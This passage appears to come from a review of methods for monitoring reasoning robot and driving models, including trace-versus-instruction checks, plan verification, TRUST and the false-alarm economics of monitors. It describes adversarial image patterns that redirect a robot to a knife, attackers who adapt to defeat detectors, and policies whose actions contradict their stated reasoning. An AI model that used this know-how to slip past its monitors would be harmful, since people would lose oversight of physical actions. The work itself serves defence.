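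GraspVLA's trace contains a box around the object it is about to grasp. A separate object detector, which can search for anything described in words, looks for the requested object in the camera image and draws its own box, and the program compares the two. If the user asked for the carrot and GraspVLA's box is around the knife, the program rejects the trace. MolmoAct draws a path, so the program tests whether that path is consistent with where the detector locates the requested object. InstructVLA writes its subtask in words, so this check doesn't need an image. A small language model converts the instruction and the subtask into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program measures how similar the lists are.

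Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on the same task. They report its results as differences from their own, and the last two columns are calculated from those differences.

| Trace | Attacks rejected | Benign cases passed | Time per check | GPT-5: attacks rejected | GPT-5: benign cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (GraspVLA) | 92.50% | 87.00% | 202 ms | 93.80% | 75.00% |
| Path (MolmoAct) | 87.42% | 77.01% | 114 ms | 79.40% | 82.80% |
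| Subtask (InstructVLA) | 91.94% | 86.07% | 2.6 ms | 100.00% | 95.50% |

The path check raises the most false alarms, at 23% of benign cases. Some of these may be justified, since even without an attack MolmoAct fails about half its tasks and may sometimes draw a path to the wrong object. GPT-5 did much better on written subtasks, but it was slower and more expensive.

The attack detector works because it uses a separate object detector, which mostly still found the carrot despite patterns designed to fool GraspVLA. But the object detector receives the same patterned image, so an attacker who knew about the defence could try to fool both models. Huang and colleagues don't report testing an attack of this kind.

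If the object detector is good enough to check GraspVLA's box, its own box might also be good enough to use instead. GraspVLA nearly always follows its trace, so supplying the detector's box would probably send the arm back to the carrot, and the attacker would then have to target the detector.

### Why most alarms would be false

A detection rate of 92.5% sounds high, but attacks are presumably rare. As an illustration, assume that one task in 1,000 involves an attack. Let p be that share, d the detection rate and f the share of benign tasks that raise an alarm. The chance that an alarm is real is

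p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

For the box check, the detection rate d is 92.5% and the false alarm rate f is 13%. In a million tasks there would be 1,000 attacks. The check would detect 925 of them and raise 129,870 false alarms, so only about 0.7% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

If 13% is the false-alarm rate for a single trace and the robot writes many traces per task, more than 13% of benign tasks would raise an alarm. With ten independent checks per task, about 75% would raise at least one. The true figure would be lower because false alarms would tend to cluster in the same tasks.

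A robot that shut down at every alarm would be useless at these rates. Asking a question such as "Do you want the knife?" would be less disruptive and might be acceptable for one task in eight, especially if the robot asked only about dangerous objects. In the same illustration, if a task raises no alarm, the chance that it is under attack falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11,600.

### Choosing actions that fulfil the plan

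*Do What You Say* describes a method that compares the action with the plan while the robot is running. The researchers trained the reactive policy π0 to write a plan in text, listing all the steps, those it has finished and the next one. At each new step, the method does the following:

1. The model proposes ten different action sequences for the step. Each continues until the model is ready to update its plan.
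2. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
3. GPT-4o looks at images of the starting scene and the predicted result, and judges whether the result fulfils the written step.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

The tests used ten long tabletop tasks from LIBERO and altered versions of them, plus 13 new combinations of familiar tasks, with 50 simulated trials per task. These are the success rates after training on the largest of three datasets:

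| Test | π0, no trace | With trace, unchecked | With trace, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The check improved results, but on new combinations its benefit depended on a capable model. After training on the smallest dataset, the success rate on two such tasks was 18% without the check and 16% with it. The check can only choose among the ten proposals, so it can't help if none of them is good.

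None of these tests involved an attacker. The method also assumes the written plan is correct, so it could make some attacks more effective. Patterns aimed only at InstructVLA's trace made the model write the attacker's subtask, but the robot rarely completed it. Selecting the action sequence that best fits that subtask might lead the robot to complete it. The method therefore also needs to check the plan against the instruction.

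This method would be harder to use on a real robot. In the experiments, copies of the simulator predicted the results, so the predictions were about as good as possible. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed virtual copy of them. GPT-4o also took 7 to 10 seconds per query, although it ran in the background and only once per candidate sequence.

### Checking a car's path against its explanation

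A driving trace is hard to compare with a path because the trace describes lanes and other vehicles, while the path is a list of coordinates. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) hand-labelled 150 pairs of traces and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulated scenes. A third of the traces were unreliable, mostly because the camera images didn't support their claims about the scene. For 26 of the 100 reliable traces, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

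In one example, the trace included a plan to nudge left around a trash bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Relative to the centre of the lane, though, the car moved left as planned, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. Manalu and colleagues' left-or-right test would presumably have counted this path as contradicting the trace.

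Yu and colleagues asked four language models to judge whether each path matched its trace. All four did better when given positions relative to the lane. With those positions, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

Paths that contradicted their traces were also more likely to be unsafe. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and seven of those contradicted their traces. The best monitor flagged all seven, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths, so 28% of its alarms were for unsafe paths. The other two unsafe paths matched their traces, so even a perfect consistency check would miss them.

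For comparison, the researchers ran monitors that ignore the trace. These looked for unusual camera images or for road users that the car could reach within two seconds. The best one flagged four of the nine unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. This is weak evidence for the value of the trace, because none of these monitors examined the planned path. A monitor that checked whether the planned path would hit something would have been a stronger baseline.

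The results also exclude eight of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150, because people had removed the cases with unreliable traces before the monitors ran. A car would need a program to identify those traces. The study also did not include an attacker.

### Checking the trace against the scene

*When Reasoning Helps Action* presents TRUST, a separate neural network that could separate correct traces from incorrect ones. It receives the same images as the robot, along with the trace as the robot's model generates it. After each token, it estimates whether the finished trace will be correct, meaning that its claims fit the scene and the proposed behaviour is appropriate. On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST's predictions matched an AI judge's verdicts 88.9% of the time. It flagged 86.4% of the incorrect traces and 10.3% of the correct ones. On a sample of 100 scenes judged by a different AI model,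 it flagged 71.2% of the incorrect traces.

TRUST can also steer the model towards words that it predicts will lead to a correct trace. On 300 difficult simulated clips, this reduced the number with collisions from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%) but increased computing time by about 81%. The researchers didn't test the steering against manipulated images, which might mislead TRUST too. TRUST receives the same images as Alpamayo and belongs to the same family of vision-language models, so the two may share weaknesses.

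The paper also suggests that comparing the trace with the action would work badly on DeepThinkVLA. When that model wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved accordingly during the next ten actions only 9.0% of the time. They moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the cases with little movement are probably harmless, since a closed hand doesn't need to close again. But a monitor that flagged only opposite movements would still raise an alarm for about one such statement in seven with no attacker present. Training a model for consistency, as Foutter and colleagues did with their driving planner, might reduce these false alarms.

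### An attacker who knows the check

Researchers often score a detector by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, a check that compared the objects in DeepThinkVLA's trace with those in the instruction scored 0.996 against simple name swaps, but 0.493 against an attacker who knew the check.

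Huang and colleagues' detection rates are therefore best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Their detector differs from this one, and the parts that use an object detector may be harder to fool, but only a test could show that.

The object-matching check also did poorly against faint changes to the camera image, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.69 for one-step gradient attacks. A simple explanation is that the attack targeted the actions, and the trace usually still named the right object. The patterns in *TRAP* do change the object in the trace, which is why a similar comparison can detect them. Trinh and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to the trace and the action changing together, since both come from the same disturbed image. That would defeat a comparison between trace and action, but their check mainly compares the trace with the instruction,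 which the attack does not change.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that a policy can produce an unsafe action while its reasoning text stays unchanged, so a monitor must also check the action.

### Did monitoring fail to help?

Trinh and colleagues also tried combining their trace check with an action check, which measures how much a movement differs from those in normal runs of the same task. They report that the robot's success rate was never higher with the combined checks than with no monitor. With DeepThinkVLA under the ten-step image attack, the robot completed 49.8% of its tasks with no monitor, 48.8% with the trace check alone and 42.2% with both checks weighted equally.

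This result was inevitable because the monitor could only stop the robot, and the researchers counted every stopped run as a failure. Stopping a run that would have failed anyway left the success rate unchanged, and stopping one that would have succeeded lowered it. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their setup made a higher success rate impossible, but they still call beating the undefended rate a precondition for any viable defence. No monitor that only stops the robot could meet that condition, however accurate it was. A monitor can raise task success only if something useful follows the alarm, such as a second attempt or a question to the user.

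A fairer measure would compare the harmful runs that a monitor stops with the good runs that it ruins. The paper doesn't record which runs were harmful, but its flag rates show how many failing runs each monitor stopped:

| Monitor | Normal runs flagged | Failing attacked runs stopped | Successful attacked runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace check | 3.7% | 6% | 2% |
| Action check | 3.5% | 24% | 15% |
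| Both, equally weighted | 8.5% | 40% | 15% |

By this measure the monitors had some effect, and most of it came from the action check, which stopped about four times as many failing runs as the trace check at almost the same rate of false alarms. This is unsurprising because the attack targeted the actions.

Whether such a monitor is worth using depends on the costs. Let H be the harm that stopping an attack prevents, C the cost of interrupting a normal task, s the share of harmful runs stopped and f the share of normal runs flagged. With attacks making up a share p of all tasks, the monitor pays for itself if

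p·s·H > (1 − p)·f·C

Suppose there is one attack per 1,000 tasks and the monitor stops harmful runs as often as failing ones. The harm would then have to be at least 590 times as bad as an interruption to justify the trace check, 210 times for both checks together and 140 times for the action check alone. The figure is also about 140 for Huang and colleagues' box check, but against an attack that does change the trace. Handing someone a knife could easily be 140 times as bad as an unnecessary question, but dropping a bowl probably isn't.

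However, failure and harm are different. A robot that leaves the bowl on the table has failed without hurting anyone, while one that smoothly delivers a knife may have done what the attacker wanted. Trinh and colleagues also applied their monitors to finished recordings, so they counted an alarm even if it came too late to prevent anything.

The alarm threshold can also distort the comparison. In an earlier version of the test, combining the two checks seemed to improve success by 24.6 points over the trace check alone. But the trace check was so strict that it stopped 40% to 67% of normal runs, which made almost any alternative look better. Trinh and colleagues identified the mistake and excluded the result from their main findings.

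An attacker can also adapt to the action check. When the image attack also avoided unusual movements, the AUC of the combined monitor fell from about 0.90 to 0.67 on LIBERO-Object and to 0.79 on LIBERO-Spatial.

### What the trace adds to checks on the action

Many robots already have protections that don't depend on the reasoning trace. A collision test calculates whether a planned movement would hit something, and a force limit stops the arm if it pushes too hard. A force sensor doesn't use the camera either, so a printed pattern can't distort its readings.

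But a robot that gently picks up a knife instead of a carrot may pass both tests. Comparing the trace with the instruction can reveal the wrong choice before the arm moves. The trace check is therefore most useful against attacks that redirect the robot to another object. It adds much less against attacks that make the robot crash or drop things, because the danger there is in the movement itself.

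A reactive policy produces no plan that a monitor could compare with the request. The monitor would have to infer the robot's goal from its movements, which may be impossible at first if the carrot and the knife lie in the same direction. The gripper may already be at the knife by the time the goal is clear.

Defenders of reactive policies still have other options. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) describes a program that scores proposed actions against the instruction and picks the best match. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the camera images, the robot's recent motion and its proposed actions are physically consistent. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy's internal activity to estimate how far a task has progressed, and raises an alarm when the estimate departs from expected progress. All three could in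 principle also run on a reasoning VLA, alongside a check of its trace.
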